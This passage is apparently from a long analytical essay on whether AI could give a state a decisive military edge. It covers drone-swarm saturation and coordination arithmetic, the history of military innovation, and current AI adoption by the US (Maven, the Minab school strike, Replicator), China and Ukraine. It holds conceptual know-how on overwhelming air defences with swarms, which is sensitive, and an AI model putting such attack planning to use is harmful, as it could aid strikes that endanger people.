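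Time can limit a defence as much as ammunition does. Suppose ten launchers each need five seconds per drone and can reach 5 km. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover that distance, so the launchers can engage 200 drones. If the drones fly three times as fast, as jet-powered ones might, the launchers can engage only about 67, however many interceptors are in storage. To exploit this limit, the attacker has to make the drones arrive together, since the same launchers could engage thousands spread over a night.

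A weapon that disables several drones at once, such as a microwave beam, would raise both limits. Its range and power would matter more than the number of interceptors.

### Factories, stocks and warning time

If numbers beat quality, a drone force's advantage depends on how many drones a state has, how fast it can replace them, and whether it can launch them together. A lead of a few months in AI provides none of these. A factory that made 50 fighters a month would need 19 months to build RAND's force of 950, and another 13 months to replace the 646 lost in the battle.

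A rival would probably notice the new factories and large orders for motors and batteries, but it might misjudge the size of the stock. ScienceBlog reports that pilotless aircraft could sit in storage for years, like missiles, and small drones fit into ordinary shipping containers. The rival would be most likely to respond in time if it watched production capacity and began expanding its own defences before it knew how many drones it faced.

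Even a rich state may be slow to field large numbers of drones. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to the Pentagon's plans. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American superiority would erode in a long war if opponents produced more weapons and adapted faster. The country that gains most from cheap drones could therefore be one with slightly worse AI but much better factories. Its advantage would resemble Mitre's systemic shift more than the sudden arrival of a wonder weapon.

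### Whether coordination can replace numbers

Proponents of drone swarms can reply that RAND's limit on quality is based on aircraft with human pilots, and that AI could make drones fight far better as a group than they do separately. An article in War on the Rocks defines a true swarm by this feature, saying it "achieves more than the sum of its parts", and reports that American industry has so far failed to deliver one.

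The simulations give this reply some support. In one simulation by Clark and colleagues, 40 drones attacked a target defended by 40 others with identical weapons and flight performance. The attackers were programmed to avoid the defenders, while the defenders flew straight at them. The attackers spread out, flew around the defenders, and destroyed all of them and the target. They won because they followed a different movement rule, which can be copied onto every drone for free.

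Sharing information about which targets have been destroyed could help even more. Suppose 400 drones attack 200 targets, and each drone has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If planners assign two drones to each target in advance, about eight targets survive. If 200 drones attack first and the rest then split up among the 40 or so surviving targets, five to each, there is about a 99 per cent chance that nothing survives. For an attacker who must destroy everything, this is a very large improvement with the same hardware, and it is the best argument that a swarm could be more than a cheap way to add numbers.

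But the second group must be able to detect which targets the first group destroyed, and all the drones must be able to reach every remaining target. The attacker must also know where the targets are, and the drones must carry warheads that can destroy them, which rules out submarines at sea and missiles in silos. Decoys would use up some of the drones.

Defenders also benefit from coordination. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that a defender launching all its identical interceptors at once against identical threats does best by spreading them as evenly as possible. With 100 interceptors, 100 drones and a 90 per cent chance of success per shot, about 10 drones get through. If each interceptor picks its target at random, about 40 get through, because several interceptors go after some drones and none go after others.

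Fairly simple coordination may provide most of the benefit. In the worst simulated attacks in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), 80 per cent of the attackers reached their target when each defender chased the nearest one, but only 25 per cent did when the defenders divided the attackers among themselves. More sophisticated tactics based on game theory did no better. The defenders or their coordinator could always see every drone, which a real enemy would try hard to prevent. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), coordinated defenders without sensing errors stopped 99.9 per cent of attackers over 5,000 simulated attacks.

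Much of the benefit of coordination comes from avoiding waste, and an army can avoid only so much waste. In Hong's problem, no assignment of interceptors can reduce the number of drones that get through below 10. To stop more, the defender would need more interceptors, better ones, or time for a second shot. A swarm has the same limit if each drone can destroy only one target. Better manoeuvring could add more, as it did in the battle of 40 against 40, but the losing side there followed a crude rule that its programmers could have changed.

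A state could still surprise its rival by upgrading the software on a large stored fleet, because satellites wouldn't detect the change. The rival would know roughly how many drones the state had but could badly underestimate what they could do together. Commanders would also need a plan for using the drones. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that drone swarms can make attacking practical again if armed forces combine them with a clear operational concept. His examples are Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea, where an attacker might gain a great deal without destroying all of its opponent's forces.

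## What the history of military innovation shows about inventing and adopting

Armed forces have often owned a new weapon for years before anyone worked out how best to use it, and the state that worked it out was not always the inventor. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose work Mitre cited to the senators, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights.

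### Paying for a weapon and reorganising to use it

Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory. Financially, the cost of each unit matters most, and a technology that civilians also buy is cheaper to adopt than a purely military one. On the organisational side, he looks at how narrowly an armed force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime to disrupt its habits. According to *Book Review*, a 2018 essay on the theory in the Yale Review of International Studies, he expects that expensive innovations will usually strengthen states that are already powerful, while cheap ones will usually threaten them. He also expects the first adopter to keep its lead longer when an innovation requires a lot of reorganisation, presumably because a rival can buy or steal equipment much faster than it can retrain its officers.

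Horowitz tests the theory on four innovations. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes what happened in each case.

| Innovation | Cost | Reorganisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Major powers pulled ahead, and more states could afford them later |
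| Dreadnought battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, which had a large old fleet to replace |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the older Provisional IRA did not |

The theory suggests different futures for cyber weapons and drone swarms. A cyber weapon that a small specialist unit could operate would resemble nuclear weapons, which are very expensive to develop but disturb the rest of the armed forces little. Its first owner might gain a lot quickly, then lose the lead as soon as rivals could afford one. Drone swarms would be cheaper, but an air force run by pilots would have to give money and status to people who don't fly. If Horowitz is right, a lead in swarms would come more slowly and last longer.

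Critics doubt that Horowitz can measure an organisation's ability to change. According to *Book Review*, the argument risks becoming circular, because a researcher may be tempted to call an armed force adaptable because it adapted. An old organisation might also have survived because it is good at changing. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of history and security, critics argue that a terrorist group's size indicates its rigidity better than its age does. North Korea obtained nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, so determination can make up for a lack of money.

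### Two British inventions

The Royal Navy built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. Horowitz (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that because the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes that helped battleships aim. The United States and Japan, rising naval powers with less invested in battleships, came to use carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. In December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers crippled the American battle fleet at Pearl Harbor. Six months later, at Midway, American carrier aircraft sank four of those carriers.

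Britain understood the potential of carrier aircraft. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from a single British carrier disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. But the navy had lacked full control of its carrier aircraft from 1918, when the government moved its pilots into the new Royal Air Force, until 1939.

Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (2022) that the American and Japanese navies both had the latest carriers and aircraft, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage from how they organised and operated them. This probably gives organisation too much credit. Japan massed its carriers into a single striking force before the United States did, and the United States then built far more carriers than Japan could.

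Postwar history is better evidence for Horowitz's view. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, even though everyone could see how carriers worked. By 2018 China had been working on it for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent. Launching and recovering aircraft at sea, and coordinating them with the rest of a fleet, takes skills that a navy can't get by copying a design.

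Britain was also the first to use tanks, on the Somme on 15 September 1916. About a third of its 49 tanks broke down or got stuck before reaching the starting line, and the attack gained little. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 400 tanks broke through the German line, but the Germans retook most of the ground within three weeks.

In May 1940 Germany attacked in the west with about 2,400 tanks. France alone had more than 3,000, many with thicker armour and heavier guns. Both sides also had trucks, radios and aircraft. France asked for an armistice within six weeks. Horowitz attributes Germany's success to a new way of combining this equipment, now known as blitzkrieg. Daniels notes that the German army separated its tanks from the infantry so that the tanks could advance at their own speed.

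Germany, which had faced enemy tanks in the First World War, therefore gained the most from the tank, 24 years after its first use. Germany's case also fits Horowitz's idea that defeat weakens old habits, because the Versailles treaty had reduced its army to 100,000 men without tanks, and its officers had to rebuild it almost from nothing. Weisiger's account of the Ardennes suggests that luck and Allied mistakes also contributed. The advantage didn't last, because by 1943 the Soviet army had learned to fight in much the same way, with more tanks.

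The fall of France makes it harder to separate wonder weapons from systemic shifts, because it shows that slow changes in training and organisation can produce a result as sudden, for the victim, as any new device. France was a major power, and it collapsed in six weeks although Germany used no weapon that France lacked. An analyst who compared the two sides' tanks in April 1940 would have had little reason to expect this.

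### The V-2

Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, came closer than the tank to the popular idea of a wonder weapon. From September 1944, German crews fired about 3,000 of them, mostly at London and Antwerp. The missile arrived faster than sound, so people in the target city had no warning, and nobody could stop it once it was in the air.

The V-2 made no difference to the outcome of the war. Each missile carried about a tonne of explosive, could miss its target by several kilometres, and flew only once. All the V-2s together delivered about 3,000 tonnes in under seven months, less than the Royal Air Force dropped on Dortmund in a single raid on 12 March 1945. The V-2 killed thousands of civilians, and probably more prisoners died building it. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the resources Germany put into the V-2 and the V-1 flying bomb in the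 last year and a half could have produced 24,000 fighters.

Adoption-capacity theory doesn't explain the V-2's failure very well. The German army created units to fire the missile and they fired it as intended, much as some German pilots learned to fly the Me 262 jet. But the missile needed better guidance or a far more powerful warhead, and Germany had neither. The United States and the Soviet Union took over many of the engineers and, by the end of the 1950s, were putting nuclear warheads on long-range missiles. The V-2 was impossible to intercept, but it did too little damage to be decisive. A cyber weapon that always got into its target but caused only short failures would have the same weakness.

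### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The atomic bomb is the best historical case for believing in wonder weapons. The United States developed it in secret in about three years, for roughly $2 billion, and tested it on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later the United States used the weapon to destroy Hiroshima and then Nagasaki, and Japan announced its surrender within days. No other state had such a weapon until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

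The United States did not need to spend decades reorganising its forces around the bomb. *Book Review* points out that even one nuclear weapon can change the balance of power, and that using it takes comparatively little skill. But dropping the bomb still required trained crews and a suitable aircraft, which the United States already had. The crews flew modified B-29s, long-range bombers that had cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, more than the bomb itself.

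Historians still argue about how much the atomic bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima, and American submarines, mines and firebombing had already wrecked the Japanese economy. At the least, the bomb helped end a war that the United States was winning. Afterwards, it let the United States send most of its soldiers home while offering Western Europe some protection from a much larger Soviet army.

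The United States gained much less from its atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although those aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. It also supplied West Berlin by air for almost a year. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting down the transport planes.

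Part of the explanation is that the United States had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. In the meantime, Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe. The monopoly was therefore not a decisive advantage against a major power.

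The history of the atomic bomb still supports the believers more than it first appears to. American leaders never seriously tried to exploit their lead by attacking, and a more ruthless government might have. America also had few bombs, whereas the owner of a cyber weapon could copy it for almost nothing. The closest parallel to a cyber weapon that worked would be America having thousands of bombs in 1946, and nobody knows what would have happened then. But a defender could block a cyber weapon by repairing the flaw it exploits, and the Soviet Union had no such defense against the bomb.

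The American lead in nuclear weapons also ended sooner than the United States expected. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had obtained the American plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. A government that plans to use a lead in its fourth or fifth year may find that the lead has already gone.

### An engine rather than a weapon

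Horowitz argues in a 2018 article that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a missile, a submarine or a tank. An engine affects a war only through the machines it powers, such as trucks, tanks and aircraft, and each of these requires different training and a different kind of unit. Nikolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, but in 1940 most of the German army still moved on foot and by horse behind its few armoured divisions.

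Horowitz describes two ways military AI might spread. If it stays close to commercial AI, companies will spread it around the world, rivals will catch up quickly, and whoever organises best will win. If the most important uses have no civilian equivalent, as might be true of software that coordinates an entire battle, rivals will have to steal or reinvent them, and the first adopter will keep its lead for longer. He was writing about systems built for a single task, years before ChatGPT. He mostly left AGI aside, but thought it unlikely that one country could get far enough ahead to consolidate its gains before others caught up.

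Horowitz has kept to this view as AI has improved. He worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, and in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he called AI "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget". He thinks people who look for AI's equivalent of the stealth bomber misunderstand the technology. He also worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but their government will adopt them slowly, and that China will make them later but adopt them faster.

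The most detailed study of how a general-purpose technology changes war is about electricity. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) traces it from the practical dynamos of the 1870s to the Second World War and finds three features they expect of any such technology.

Electricity improved searchlights, signalling, the aiming and firing of guns, and submarine propulsion. Most of these improvements were modest, and electricity's military effect came from all of them combined.

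New technology can strengthen a country's industry. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, which helped make mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

Navies were slow to integrate radio. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but its network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because radio let commanders on land send orders to captains who had previously been out of reach at sea, and senior officers saw this as a threat to their authority on board.

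Many people at the time expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. They were right that it would transform war, but nearly always wrong about how. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that would bring peace to the world by killing whole armies at the flip of a switch. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would flash over hundreds of miles and consume everything in their path. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether one was possible. He thought it unlikely, and told the ministry that he was working on the more promising problem of detecting things by radio. That work led to radar, which played a pivotal part in the Second World War.

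Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about who gains when civilians lead in a technology. He suggests that commercial technology spreads quickly and narrows the gap between strong and weak armed forces. They reply that electrifying an entire military is harder than acquiring one device, because it takes a large civilian industry to supply parts and engineers. Their example is Russia before the First World War. Its military trained scientists, bought equipment and made excellent electric mines, but the country had no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

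To check that Russia was not simply bad at everything new, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills. The Russian navy was much closer to the British with this technology. The test is clever but imperfect, because Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines and could no longer get them in wartime. Ding and Dafoe accept that they can't generalise very far from a single technology.

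They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. They allow that adoption may be getting faster in general. AI has improved much faster since 2021 than most people expected, but they argue that rapid progress in a technology is different from rapid adoption by armed forces.

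Even when the average delay is long, a single early use of a technology can matter enormously. The same researchers credit the telegraph with helping Prussia to mobilise quickly and win in 1870. In the First World War, British codebreakers exposed a German telegram that helped bring the United States into the war. The history of electricity does not rule out a state gaining a decisive advantage from one use of AI long before AI has spread through its armed forces.

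### What an armed force has to supply

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay examines what AI needs from the organisation that uses it. He treats machine learning as a cheap source of prediction, including filling in missing information such as what an image shows. When the price of prediction falls, the good data and sound judgement used with it become more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

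The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified eight conditions under which machine learning does well, including plentiful examples, clear goals with quick feedback, a situation that changes slowly, and no need for long chains of reasoning or common sense. Lindsay finds that combat meets few of them. The best military uses of machine learning are therefore in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, where armed forces already follow standard procedures.

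Some of this is out of date, because AI is no longer limited to automating a narrow prediction. A system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can follow a long chain of reasoning. The conditions that depend on the nature of war have held up better. Enemies still adapt and deceive. A government's leaders still have vague and disputed aims in a war, and a more capable model can't settle what those leaders want.

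Lindsay's best example is the Reagan administration's plan in the 1980s to have computers run a defence against Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. He argued that military software becomes reliable through use. Programmers flew by helicopter to navy ships to fix software, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile defence would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. A state planning a splendid first strike also could not learn from failure in battle, as armies did with tanks at the Somme and Cambrai.

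Daniels offers a way of telling how far this learning has gone. He uses a framework that Andrew Marshall, who long directed the Pentagon's internal think tank, adapted from Soviet writing in the 1980s. A "revolution in military affairs" has four elements:

- **Technological change**, such as a better engine.
- **Military systems**, such as a tank that uses it.
- **Operational innovation**, a new way of using the system to win.
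- **Organisational adaptation**, new units and careers built around that way of fighting.

Britain had the first two elements in 1916, and Germany had all four in 1940. In December 2022, Daniels judged that AI had brought rapid but uneven technological change and some immature systems, and that neither the United States nor China had made much progress on the last two elements. That was only three weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the Pentagon was planning to put commercial language models on its classified and unclassified networks. This belongs to the second element, because installing a model on a network does not by itself change how a brigade fights or which officers get promoted.

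### How far the pattern can be trusted

The historical pattern rests on a few cases, and writers chose most of them because they already knew the outcome. They return to the carrier and the tank because both illustrate adoption well. Ding and Dafoe mention a review that collected 60 cases of military innovation from 73 books and articles but did not include electricity. If scholars can overlook something that important, their lists are not a fair sample of how technology has changed war.

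Even a fair sample of 60 innovations with no wonder weapon among them would only just cast doubt on the idea that one innovation in 20 is a wonder weapon, because at that rate a list of 60 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. And the actual record includes the atomic bomb, which some people would count as one.

The lists also mostly compare major powers with each other. When the gap between opponents is wider, superior weapons have sometimes decided the outcome. At Omdurman in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with modern rifles, artillery and machine guns killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men. Lindsay calls such battles exceptional because opponents usually change along with the weapons. The gap in 1898 reflected generations of industrial growth. Anyone who expects AI to open an equally wide gap between the United States and China would need to show that this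 could happen within a few years.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, accept that general-purpose technologies have often shifted power more than particular weapons have. The former US navy secretary Richard Danzig told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation. But they also ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on underwater sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, before the last planned Columbia-class submarine had gone on its first patrol. Armed forces have no experience of anything like this. The tenfold figure is only a supposition, and OpenAI benefits if governments believe that AI is this powerful. But if research did speed up that much, the 24 years between the Somme and the fall of France would be a poor guide to how long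 armed forces had to adapt.

AI also differs from every earlier case because it could help its owner adopt it. An AI system might write training manuals and test a thousand ways of using the technology, which could remove much of the delay caused by a shortage of skilled people. It would do less to reduce the delay caused by people protecting their positions. The American captains who resisted radio did so because they understood quite well what it could do.

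## How armed forces are adopting AI today

The armed forces of the United States, China and Ukraine are trying to adopt AI quickly. American commanders have used it at the largest scale, to choose targets. Ukraine has moved fastest with drones. China has published a great deal about its plans but has shown much less of what its units have.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. The first version used AI to look for vehicles and people in the video. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees objected. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which shows satellite images and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers match targets with weapons.

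In early February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The project had begun almost seven years earlier, and according to Airwars, the US military had never before publicly linked the system to particular strikes.

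The delay was partly technical and partly institutional. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times. Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war* describes a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, based on more than 200 interviews, about the small group who pushed the project through despite the Pentagon's inertia.

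Maven saved staff a lot of work once they had learned to use it. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led its development at the army's XVIII Airborne Corps, said it let them plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's summary of an investigation by The Economist. He was praising his own project, but American targeting was much faster in the war with Iran soon afterwards.

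O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. That is one target every 86 seconds, and about twelve times as many as in the 2024 strikes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

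By then Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. According to Air Force Times, the system used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But O'Connor writes that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale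 with military victory".

After nine years of adopting AI, the United States therefore had an advantage in speed, but not a decisive military advantage, even against a much weaker state without nuclear weapons. As with the cyber operations, American superiority in other weapons makes it hard to judge how much AI contributed.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The first day's targets included the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media reported 182. Just Security identifies the weapon as an American Tomahawk cruise missile.

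The building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which was summarising American press reports, American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The main database, which Central Command relied on, still listed the site as military.

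Officials and journalists disagree about why nobody caught the mistake. Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

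Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different explanation. People would have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and anyone who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. If this account is right, more use of AI might have saved the school.

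Other reports describe haste and cuts to civilian protection. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". ProPublica found that the Trump administration had sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths the year before the war. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists reduced staffing for preventing civilian harm among the inquiry's reported findings, so its headline is more one-sided than the findings.

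These accounts can be reconciled. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. That person could still have relied too much on AI by approving a recommendation without checking it. The inquiry might settle how much each failure contributed. Central Command received its findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

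Errors in target data are an old problem, but they become more dangerous when a force strikes faster. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries in a target database are wrong. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one wrong place, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit ten. If a proper check takes one person half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A command that has used AI to cut its planning staff may not have that many people. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that if AI just copies what armed forces already do, it can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer afterwards.

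The error would also worry an attacker who didn't care about civilians, because a disarming strike depends on the same kind of records. A missile that hits a school doesn't destroy what the attacker meant to hit. Maven made planning much faster, but it didn't update a seven-year-old entry.

### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified. T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase, said thousands more were on contract and considered it a success, Aviation Today (2025) reported.

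Supporters also argue that Replicator's main achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). They may prove right, but in a war in August 2025, the US could have used only the Replicator drones delivered by then.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Responsible Statecraft, reported that some of the drones were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. Officials had chosen some that were unfinished or existed only as ideas. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could command many different drones and attack with them. Without good command software, even thousands of drones would have acted more like separate weapons fired together than a coordinated swarm. The US Department of Defense (2024) added software to increase the drones' autonomy in a second round of selections,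 fifteen months into the programme.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within US Special Operations Command, The Washington Times reported. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’*, the group focuses on larger attack drones, while a separate programme called Drone Dominance buys smaller ones. Puresource News reports that the White House asked for $54.6 billion for the group in 2027, about 240 times its initial allocation for 2026. All but about $1 billion of that would come from a separate budget bill, and the group would have up to five years to commit it.

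Like Horowitz, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at CNAS, argues that the military contest in AI depends more on adoption than on spending. His view fits the Pentagon's 2024 budget request, which included $1.8 billion for AI out of $842 billion, or about 0.2 per cent, although that figure may leave out AI built into other weapons programmes. The request for the new drone group is far larger, but money alone wouldn't have fixed Replicator's unfinished designs or its missing command software.

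### What China has published

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plan to match or overtake the American military by mid-century. Xi Jinping has described three steps: acquiring modern weapons, connecting them digitally, and using AI to manage the information and automate the weapons. The last step is called "intelligentization". Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, studied this last step for RAND by reviewing more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025.

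Most of the research concerns the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Chinese researchers are developing AI to recognise radar jamming, track ships and divide targets among drones. Officers hope AI will let them strike before an enemy can react. One professor at a military university wrote of opening a "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. That is close to the hope for a wonder weapon, though the official timetable runs for decades.

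The clearest evidence of actual use is in logistics, where local army, navy and air force units report using AI to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or make drones cooperate, and no evidence that units were doing either. The closest example was a state television report in January 2026 about researchers testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, which divide tasks among themselves. A research test does not show that a military unit could do this under jamming.

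Chinese military authors are fairly open about the obstacles to adopting AI. They say the People's Liberation Army (PLA) lacks real-world data, especially for underwater operations and air combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has much less combat data than Russia or Ukraine. They also worry that commanders know too little about AI. The PLA has long criticised officers for five failings, including an inability to judge a situation or make decisions independently. Some of its researchers want to give junior commanders more freedom, but RAND (2026) expects this to happen unevenly because Beijing prefers central political control.

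Some authors warn of "information cocoons", in which officers overlook anything the AI has not shown them. If the reports about Minab are right, something similar happened at Central Command.

The study can't establish how far behind the PLA is. Wang and colleagues could read only the abstracts of some articles, and journals are a better guide to what researchers are studying than to what equipment units have. The PLA may also keep its most sensitive work secret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the PLA's requests to suppliers and found that it was seeking AI to support decisions, including the choice of targets. The PLA therefore wants a system like Maven, but the requests don't show whether it has one.

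The PLA can also draw on China's civilian industries, including automated warehouses, self-driving vehicles and the world's largest producers of cheap drones. These could help the PLA catch up quickly in transport and supply, where a military truck does much the same job as a commercial one, but they would help less with training commanders.

### How Ukraine gets drone software to its units

Ukraine, which has had less time and money than the United States or China, has built institutions to connect small firms directly with soldiers. The government set up Brave1 in April 2023 to give developers grants, arrange tests and introduce them to the military. Products that pass a simplified approval process can go on sale to military units. Since 2025, brigades have been able to order drones through online markets such as Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence, so they don't have to accept what a central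 office chooses.

Units also earn points by uploading videos of successful attacks, and can spend the points on equipment. In the spring of 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points, and a Vampire, a heavy drone that drops bombs, cost 43. The most successful units therefore get more drones, and firms learn which products soldiers prefer. Developers are often in direct contact with drone crews, so they can fix software faults within days.

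In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems, which gave drone specialists their own commanders and career path. In January 2026 Brave1 and Palantir opened a secure store of battlefield data that firms can use to train AI. Chinese researchers say they lack this kind of data.

Letting brigades choose their own equipment leaves them with many different models, which makes repairs and training harder. Awarding points can also encourage units to pursue whatever looks good on video. Feldstein sees a similar problem among American leaders, who he thinks paid too much attention to the number of targets.

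Ukrainian firms have moved quickly while, according to Air Force Times, keeping a human in charge of the decision to attack. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

By 2024 Ukraine was buying more than a million small drones a year, while Replicator took two years to deliver hundreds of systems. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of Replicator's drones were larger and had to meet stricter requirements. Ukraine was also fighting for its survival, which made it much easier to overrule people who defended existing practices. But Ukraine's experience shows that an armed force can reorganise within two or three years if it has to.

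### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

These three countries did most of this work with AI that could do little to help. Newer models strengthen the main objection to expecting a gradual shift, which is that AI could help with its own adoption. Today's AI can write the software that connects a new system to old databases, plan a production line, and tutor soldiers in using new equipment. It could also have helped write the command software that Replicator lacked.

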